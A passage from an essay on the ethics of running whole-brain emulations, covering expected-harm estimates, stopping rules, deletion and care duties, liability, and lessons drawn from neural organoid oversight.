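Restoring an emulation from a backup doesn't undo suffering that has already happened. Sandberg suggests that deleting an emulation and restoring it from a backup is a kind of partial death, which may be less bad than ordinary death because the emulation loses only its most recent memories. But if those memories were of an hour of agony, the emulation still experienced that hour, and it might experience the same hour again after every restoration without knowing it had happened before.

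An emulation's speed also matters. Beckers cites a principle from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that when the length of an experience matters morally, the relevant length is how long it lasts for the subject. An hour on the laboratory clock would contain about six weeks of experience for an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed, and less than an hour for one running slower than a real brain.

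Metzinger proposes a smaller unit, a single moment in which a system has a negative state that it takes to be real and its own. Counting these moments would avoid the need to decide how long a fragmented stream of consciousness lasts or where one episode ends and the next begins. Researchers would still have to weight the moments by intensity, and nobody knows how to detect them in an emulation.

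### An expected-harm calculation

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much each of these assumptions matters. Let the expected harm of a project be

$$E = N \times T \times s \times p \times d \times v,$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $T$ is the length of each run in hours, and $s$ is its speed relative to a living brain. The chance that emulations of this kind have experience is $p$, and $d$ is the share of runs that would be distressing if they do. Finally, $v$ is how bad the distress is, on a scale where an hour of severe pain counts as 1.

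Suppose a company makes 1,000 runs of ten hours each at normal speed, with $p = 0.1$, $d = 0.05$ and $v = 0.5$. Then

$$E = 1{,}000 \times 10 \times 1 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 25,$$

which is equivalent to 25 hours of severe pain. Suppose also that the project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a treatment that would spare patients 100,000 hours of severe pain, so its expected benefit is 100 hours. The last column of the table gives the value of $p$ at which the harm would equal this benefit.

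| Change to the starting assumptions | Expected harm (hours) | Chance of experience at which harm equals benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 40% |
| 1% chance of experience | 2.5 | 40% |
| Distress as bad as severe pain | 50 | 20% |
| Distress in half the runs | 250 | 4% |
| Each run lasts 30 days | 1,800 | 0.6% |
| Runs are 1,000 times faster | 25,000 | 0.04% |
| Every 50 runs are exact replicas and count as one | 0.5 | None, as the benefit is always greater |

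Under the starting assumptions, the benefit is four times the harm. But if the company runs its emulations 1,000 times as fast, the harm exceeds the benefit even with only a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have experience. If each run contained only 0.3 of an experience, as Bostrom's view of unreliable hardware might allow, the harm would fall to 7.5 hours.

The result also depends on how one compares harms with benefits. Someone who agrees with Beckers that causing suffering is especially bad, or with Metzinger that imposed risks are worse than accepted ones, might weight the emulations' suffering ten times as heavily. The harm would then count as 250 hours, and the project would no longer look worthwhile. The sum also leaves out Basl's concern and most of the wrongs on Bradley and Saad's list.

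The expected harm of 25 hours is also a probability-weighted average of two possible outcomes. There is a 90 percent chance that emulations of this kind can't have experience, in which case there is no harm. There is a 10 percent chance that they can, in which case about 50 emulations suffer for ten hours each, which counts as 250 hours at this level of distress.

Metzinger could fairly object that made-up probabilities don't make the risk calculable, since nobody has a good estimate of $p$ or $d$. But the company controls the number, length and speed of its runs, which greatly affect the risk. A few short, slow runs might be defensible on assumptions that would rule out anything like Emma's development.

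The probabilities would also change as the emulations improved. Suppose the crudest versions have a 2 percent chance of having experience, and a 50 percent chance of being in distress if they do. With the other starting assumptions unchanged, the expected harm of 1,000 runs is 50 hours. Later versions might have a 40 percent chance of having experience, and a 5 percent chance of being in distress if they do. The expected harm would then double to 100 hours, even though the engineers had removed nine-tenths of the faults that cause distress.

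## Duties during and after a trial

If trials go ahead, developers will decide how many emulations to make, how long and how fast each one runs, and what happens to it afterwards. Medicine and animal research have rules for similar choices, but regulators wrote them for subjects that nobody can copy, pause or restore.

### Before a trial

A trial that can't answer the research question puts a subject at risk for no benefit. *Can software suffer?*, a Cision press release about Sandberg's 2014 paper, raises the question of whether emulations are accurate enough to be worthwhile scientific tools. Developers should therefore decide in advance which result would change their next step, and use the smallest system that could produce it. They may need only a few hundred model neurons to find out whether a simulation's time step is too long. To test a model of the early visual system, they can leave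 out the regions that make pain unpleasant.

The system with the fewest neurons isn't always the safest. A large piece of simulated visual cortex may be less worrying than a small model of the circuits for pain and fear. Testing parts separately also misses faults that appear only when the parts interact, so developers would eventually have to run the whole brain.

Sandberg expects developers to start with snails and flies and move on to mice. Inverse quotes him as saying, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." Starting with simpler animals lets developers find many faults before a person has to bear them, but the animals bear them instead, and an emulated mouse is less likely than a human to make its distress understood.

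Success in animals also provides limited reassurance. If $n$ independent runs produce no case of a problem, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. After 60 mouse emulations with no sign of distress, the rate could still be as high as 5 percent, and lowering this limit to 1 percent would take 300. Sixty copies of one mouse are closer to one test than to sixty, because they share the same faults. The calculation also covers only distress that somebody would have noticed, and mice, unlike humans, don't worry about being deleted.

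If scanning destroys the brain, the most defensible human volunteers are people who are about to die anyway. But some dying people will be desperate enough to overrate their chances, so a doctor with no stake in the project should discuss the decision with them. An emulation might also inherit a volunteer's severe depression or dementia. Researchers can't avoid these problems by volunteering themselves. According to Live Science, current views on self-experimentation hold that some activities are never acceptable for science, though Sandberg points out that opinions about acceptable risk have changed before.

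Developers should tell volunteers the chance of success, how many variants they plan to run and at what speed, and what will happen to the ones that fail. They should also explain who will be able to read the emulation's memories, which include other people's secrets, and who will pay to keep it running if the company closes.

Volunteers could leave instructions, such as not to restart an emulation that can't recognise its family. These instructions can't settle what a new person is owed, but they may be the best guide if the emulation can't express a view. Volunteers could also name a representative with the power to stop a run. The representative should not work for the developer.

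### Suppressing activity

In 2019 a team at Yale University, led by the neuroscientist Nenad Sestan, reported an experiment on the brains of 32 pigs from a slaughterhouse. The researchers pumped a blood substitute through the brains for six hours, starting four hours after the pigs died. Many cells regained some of their functions. The fluid contained drugs that suppress neural activity, and the researchers monitored the brains for the organised electrical activity associated with consciousness. None appeared, but they had planned to stop any that did by giving an anaesthetic and cooling the brain.

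Developers of emulations could copy this arrangement by keeping activity low unless a test requires more, watching for signs of consciousness, and agreeing beforehand what to do if they appear. These precautions would limit what they could learn. In the pig experiment, nobody could tell whether the brains would have regained organised activity without the drugs. Similarly, developers could check an emulation's wiring and the responses of single neurons while the rest of the model was silent, but they couldn't find out whether it remembered its childhood.

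Suppression should be easier in software, because developers can make every model neuron harder to excite without relying on a drug to reach it. They must suppress the whole model, because an emulation with only its speech and movement suppressed could still be awake, as a surgical patient may be after receiving a muscle relaxant but too little anaesthetic.

When a test requires a working brain, developers would need a way to relieve its pain. An article carried by MacSurfer reports Sandberg's argument that anyone who knows enough to create a digital brain capable of suffering should know enough to bypass its pain centres. Virtual painkillers might even work much better than real ones. Sandberg's argument is too optimistic about early systems. Emulation appeals partly because developers can copy a circuit without understanding it, so they could reproduce the capacity for pain before they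 knew how to turn it off.

Researchers' duties also go beyond preventing pain. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg wants scientists to ensure that emulated subjects have a high quality of life. For a mouse, that might mean a virtual nest, other mice and something to explore. A human would need company and things to do, and would probably want to know what was happening.

### Run length and stopping rules

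A short run limits how long an undetected fault can cause suffering, but its length must be measured in the emulation's time. If a supervisor takes ten minutes to notice a warning and stop the program, almost seven days pass for an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed, but only one minute for an emulation running at a tenth of normal speed. Developers who want people to supervise a trial should therefore run it slowly, and a fast run needs software that can stop it automatically.

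Developers should write the stopping rules before the run starts, since they will be tempted to excuse bad signs once they have spent money on it. The rules could require a pause if pain circuits stay more active than they were in the resting donor, or if the emulation keeps trying to escape. They should also require one if the emulation has the counterpart of an epileptic seizure, because the next adjustment might turn the seizure into organised activity. In the article carried by MacSurfer, Sandberg says that such a seizure would probably mean there was no consciousness, but that developers would be getting closer to something worrisome.

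A cautious rule will stop many harmless runs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are distressing, and the rule catches 90 percent of these but also stops 10 percent of the others. It will stop 45 distressing runs and 95 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. A drug trial that stopped so often would be hard to complete, but an emulation can resume where it left off. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, which justifies a more sensitive rule. Clinical trials often give the decision to stop to an independent committee, and emulation trials should do the same.

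### A way to object

An emulation should be able to stop its own run, preferably without persuading anyone. Developers could let it do this by pressing a button in its virtual room, saying a word or moving its eyes in a set pattern, so that one fault wouldn't disable all three. They could let an emulated mouse leave a test chamber or choose pain relief.

This doesn't help a subject that can't use any of the signals. Developers could reverse the rule, so that the run continues only if the emulation regularly signals that it is willing to go on. The run would then end if a fault cut the emulation off from its controls. Trains have a similar safeguard, which stops them if the driver collapses. The emulation might signal out of habit rather than willingness, so developers should vary what it has to do. Emulations of infants and most animals couldn't follow such a rule.

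Some objections will come from confused emulations. A patient in psychosis may refuse a treatment that would help, and doctors can sometimes override the refusal. Developers have a weaker case for overriding an emulation's objection during a test, because the test mainly benefits the developers. They could pause the emulation and ask its representative what to do next.

### Pausing, repairing and deleting

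Pausing is usually the safest response to distress. A paused emulation has no activity, so on almost any theory it feels nothing, and nobody has to decide its future immediately. But a pause that never ends is hard to distinguish from deletion. Live Science reports that Sandberg considers it uncertain whether scientists may store a damaged emulation while they try to make a better version. Storage seems acceptable if someone must review the case by a fixed date, and much less so if the developer can forget about it.

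Repairing a damaged emulation raises the question of whether it remains the same individual. Linssen and Koene point out that developers could replace all the neurons of one type with a different variant, one brain region at a time, while the model was running. A small change resembles a medical treatment, but a large one might leave a healthy emulation that had little in common with the damaged one. If developers repaired a copy and deleted the damaged original, some people would say they had killed the original, though repairing it directly would have had the same result.

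Developers could also overwrite a damaged emulation with a fresh one from the same scan. The loss depends largely on how long the emulation has been running. An emulation overwritten after ten minutes loses ten minutes of memories, something like the amnesia that follows some sedatives. One that has run for ten years may have new friends and plans, and overwriting it looks much more like killing. This is another reason to keep early runs short.

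BioEdge asks whether a deleted emulation is really dead if identical copies survive, and whether repeated deletion respects its dignity. If two copies have only just diverged, deleting one loses almost no memories or plans. But a surviving copy doesn't justify how developers treated the one they deleted, and a copy that knows it is about to be deleted may be terrified.

The duty Sandberg describes, to look after brain-damaged emulations, might also forbid researchers to shut them down, according to Live Science. But it can't require keeping every one of them running. If an emulation is in constant distress and nobody can relieve it, continuing to run it harms it, and developers should at least pause it. The decision is harder when an emulation is badly impaired but fairly content. A person with the same impairments would be entitled to go on living, and developers shouldn't treat the emulation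 differently just because it is a failed product.

Linssen and Koene suggest that a suffering emulation could ask its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. The emulation has a strong claim to end its own run, but a backup made before the fault appeared might be healthy and want to live. The operator could end the run and ask an independent person to decide what should happen to the backup.

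### Who pays and who is liable

Caring for damaged emulations could be expensive. If running and looking after one costs \$50,000 a year, and a fund earns 2 percent a year after inflation, supporting it indefinitely would take $50{,}000/0.02$, or \$2.5 million. A developer who made 200 variants and owed all of them this care would have to set aside \$500 million. Computing may become much cheaper, but requiring the money in advance would still discourage developers from making variants they didn't need, and it would protect emulations if the developer went bankrupt. Makers of implants have sometimes left their users without support.

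Linssen and Koene want clear rules on liability for two kinds of harm. An emulation may have defects from the start because the upload went wrong, or it may suffer damage later because an operator ran it for a long time at too low a fidelity. In the second case, the operator could be culpable.

Proving who was at fault would often be difficult. An emulation may have inherited its depression from the donor, or the cause may lie with the company that scanned the brain, the team that built the model or the operator that ran it. Lawmakers could require the operator to pay damages without proof of fault and let it recover the money from the others. Damages would also have to be payable after an emulation was deleted, because otherwise an operator could save money by deleting one it had injured.

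They also suggest that regulations on minimum acceptable fidelity could become a kind of human rights law for emulations. They worry that companies will sell emulation at several levels of quality, leaving people who can't afford the best to live with mental or physical impairments. Cheaper versions might cause mental disorders that don't exist in nature.

A minimum standard would protect some customers, but it might price out poorer people, some of whom would rather be impaired than dead. It would also suit trials poorly, because almost every early emulation would fall below it. If the law treated such an emulation as an illegal product, the developer's easiest way to comply would be to delete it. The standard should therefore restrict what companies may create or sell, and an emulation that fell below it should have a right to repair or care.

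A fidelity test doesn't measure welfare. A faithful copy of someone in chronic pain would pass the test and still suffer, and an inaccurate copy would fail even if it was free of that pain. Emulations may need a separate minimum standard for how they feel, though this would be much harder to measure.

### Chomanski's genie

These duties do little for emulations unless someone enforces them. Chomanski argues that emulations' extreme vulnerability would be a moral problem even if developers could prevent needless suffering, and that solving it depends more on institutions than on the conscience of individual scientists. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, only A can supply it, and A is free to withhold it. B becomes less vulnerable if other, independent people can also supply what it needs, if B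 needs it less, or if A has less freedom to refuse.

An emulation needs its hardware, its data and an environment, and whoever runs the computer can withhold them all. It could have an adult's mind and remain as dependent as a small child for its whole existence. Adults often make themselves vulnerable too, for example by falling in love or boarding a plane, but they choose to, and their survival doesn't usually depend on their friends.

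Chomanski uses a story about a man called Balthasar to test whether it is wrong to create such a being. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise probably never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alter the child's personality, intelligence and moods, or kill the child, at the press of a button. Balthasar alone will control the device for the rest of the child's life.

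In the first version, everyone in Balthasar's world always does what justice requires. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for the genie to make the offer and for Balthasar to accept it, because nobody will abuse the device. In the second version, people are selfish and enjoy hurting others. Accepting would then be wrong, and supervision wouldn't help, because the supervisors would be just as cruel. Real people fall somewhere in between. Chomanski concludes that whether it is permissible to create emulations depends largely on how others can be expected to use their power over them.

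One could object to his verdict on the first version. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, which Chomanski discusses later, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On that view, the child has a complaint even if Balthasar never touches the button. The story also gives the child a good chance of a decent life, which developers couldn't promise an early emulation. Even perfectly just developers could create a miserable emulation by mistake, so good institutions are necessary but not sufficient.

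### One overseer or several

Chomanski doubts that governments could protect emulations by licensing developers, inspecting their work and punishing abuse, because the officials would be as imperfect as the scientists. If emulations were valuable, companies would try to influence who got a licence. He cites studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and notes that there is little solid evidence that research review boards protect human subjects. Sandberg has proposed giving emulations strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of their hardware. Chomanski replies that similarly imperfect people would have to enforce these rights.

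He prefers competition. An emulation that could earn money would pay a company to protect it, and could switch to another if the first did a bad job. Rival companies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each would be a potential customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. If an emulation is the same person as the donor, the donor could arrange protection before the scan.

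How much several overseers help depends on how independent they are. If three overseers each have a 40 percent chance of missing an abuse, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is $0.4^3$, or 6.4 percent. But if they all rely on records the operator supplies, one false record could mislead all three, and the chance might be close to 40 percent.

The proposal works worst for badly damaged emulations, which need it most but can't earn money, compare companies or ask to leave. Even a healthy emulation may be unable to switch if its model works on only one company's hardware, a problem Linssen and Koene call "operator lock-in". They also warn that monopolies could develop. An operator that can edit an emulation's mind could also make it satisfied with the service.

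Chomanski accepts that competition probably won't protect emulated animals, which can't sign contracts. He suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This could give the people suing a reason to want the animals mistreated, but he imagines other institutions might develop to limit the temptation, perhaps companies that sell liability insurance to developers. The same arrangement would suit damaged human emulations. He concedes that countries might weaken their definitions of abuse to attract research, and he doesn't know how to prevent this.

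His evidence shows that central oversight often disappoints, but it doesn't show that competing companies would do better. The studies of child protection didn't compare central oversight with a market, and few people would want to leave the protection of abused children to one. A mixed system seems more promising. A public authority would set minimum standards and could enter any laboratory, while outside groups could inspect the same emulations and sue if the authority did nothing.

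### Partial brains that already exist

Doctors and scientists already work with living brain tissue that might have experiences nobody can report. After a hemispherotomy, surgeons leave the disconnected hemisphere in the skull because this benefits the patient. The Yale team took more precautions with dead pigs' brains, even though American rules on animal research didn't cover dead animals.

The most developed discussion concerns neural organoids, small balls of brain tissue grown from human stem cells. Scientists can join several to make an assembloid, or transplant them into animals. An organoid can contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain, according to *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the report of the Asilomar Conference held in California in November 2025. The participants thought current organoids were unlikely to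 be sentient, because organoids lack the connections between cortex and thalamus that consciousness is thought to need in mammals, and have no senses unless transplanted into an animal.

Even so, several participants wanted monitoring to begin before there was evidence of sentience. They proposed comparing organoids with simple animals, tracking signs such as sustained oscillations, and defining combinations of size, complexity and function that would trigger a compulsory ethical review. Current international stem cell guidelines require scientists only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the organoids are. One working group complained that nobody knows how much of this research is going on.

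The meeting generally favoured guidance over binding rules. Participants wanted an international body that could respond quickly, with authority spread across regions. Journals could ask authors to confirm that their work had passed an ethics review, and funders could make grants conditional on compliance. Past efforts to oversee genome editing, which are relevant to Chomanski's proposal, suggest that having several bodies helps oversight continue if one becomes inactive. But the bodies' advice overlapped, and none was clearly responsible for monitoring.

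In the United Kingdom, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) reached similar conclusions. It advised against new legislation for now, because organoids are models of brain tissue that aren't similar enough to brains to need immediate legal protection. It recommended that institutions keep a record of every project and that experts agree on possible markers of sentience. Finding a marker would lead to closer ethical scrutiny but wouldn't automatically stop the research.

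Neither the Asilomar Conference nor the Nuffield Council on Bioethics settled what to tell donors. The conference reached no consensus on how specific consent should be. The council recommended updating consent forms to mention organoids and described two alternatives to general consent: donors can choose from a list of permitted uses, or researchers can contact them again when a new use arises. Evidence about whether donors want to be contacted again is mixed.

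China's ethical guidelines for organoid research, issued in April 2025, call for repeated consent when research takes an unexpected direction, limits on mixing human and animal cells, and several methods of watching for signs of consciousness. According to a commentary on the guidelines, which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics consulted, they don't yet include numerical limits.

### What carries over to software

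Many of these rules would suit emulations with little change, but some depend on facts about tissue.

| Existing practice or proposal | Equivalent for emulations | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that suppress activity (pig brains) | Making model neurons harder to excite | Prevents tests of the whole brain |
| Planned response to signs of consciousness (pig brains) | Automatic pause | Developers may expect and want such signs |
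| Record of every project (Nuffield Council) | Record of every run, with its length and speed | Easy to run copies in secret |
| Review when a marker appears (both organoid reports) | Review before each larger or more complete model | A good copy has the markers from the start |
| Renewed consent for new uses (China) | Asking the emulation or its representative | The donor may be dead |

The Nuffield Council's reason for delaying legislation doesn't apply to emulations. Organoids aren't very similar to brains, but emulations are meant to be. Organoids also lack blood vessels, which limits them to a few millimetres across and gives regulators some time. Software has no such limit, and a developer with enough computing power could go from one emulation to a thousand in an afternoon.

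Consent requirements should be stricter too. Some organoid donors may worry that the tissue will keep their memories, a possibility the Asilomar Conference called scientifically implausible. But an emulation is meant to keep the donor's memories, so general permission to use someone's tissue for research shouldn't count as permission to emulate their brain.

Existing laws leave large gaps. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains that Britain's Human Tissue Act doesn't cover material made from human cells outside the body, so it would be even less likely to cover software based on a scan. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, as Chomanski notes, so extending it to emulated animals might leave out emulated mice. Sandberg told Live Science that contract law would also need updating to specify whether an agreement binds every copy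 of a person who signed it.

Laws can protect animals before anyone has proved that they suffer. Britain extended protection to crabs, lobsters and octopuses after a review judged the evidence of sentience by eight criteria, including certain neural structures and behaviours. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes this as a precautionary approach. Similar criteria would be less informative about an emulation, because its developers would have copied those structures and behaviours. An emulation that met the criteria could still give lawmakers a reason to protect it.

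Private companies may escape even the existing rules. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics warns that private research doesn't always go through established ethics review. Its example is a Swiss company that rents remote access to living neural cultures for about \$1,000 a month without requiring customers to say how they intend to use them. A company could offer emulations in the same way.

The Council also says that British tissue banks should refuse to send tissue abroad for uses that would be illegal or unethical at home. A laboratory that held a brain scan could follow the same rule, but a single leaked file would defeat it, because anyone who obtained the file could copy it. Sandberg's encrypted hardware would help prevent this, but it would also make it harder for an inspector to find out whether the emulation inside was suffering, unless the emulation or its representative held a key.
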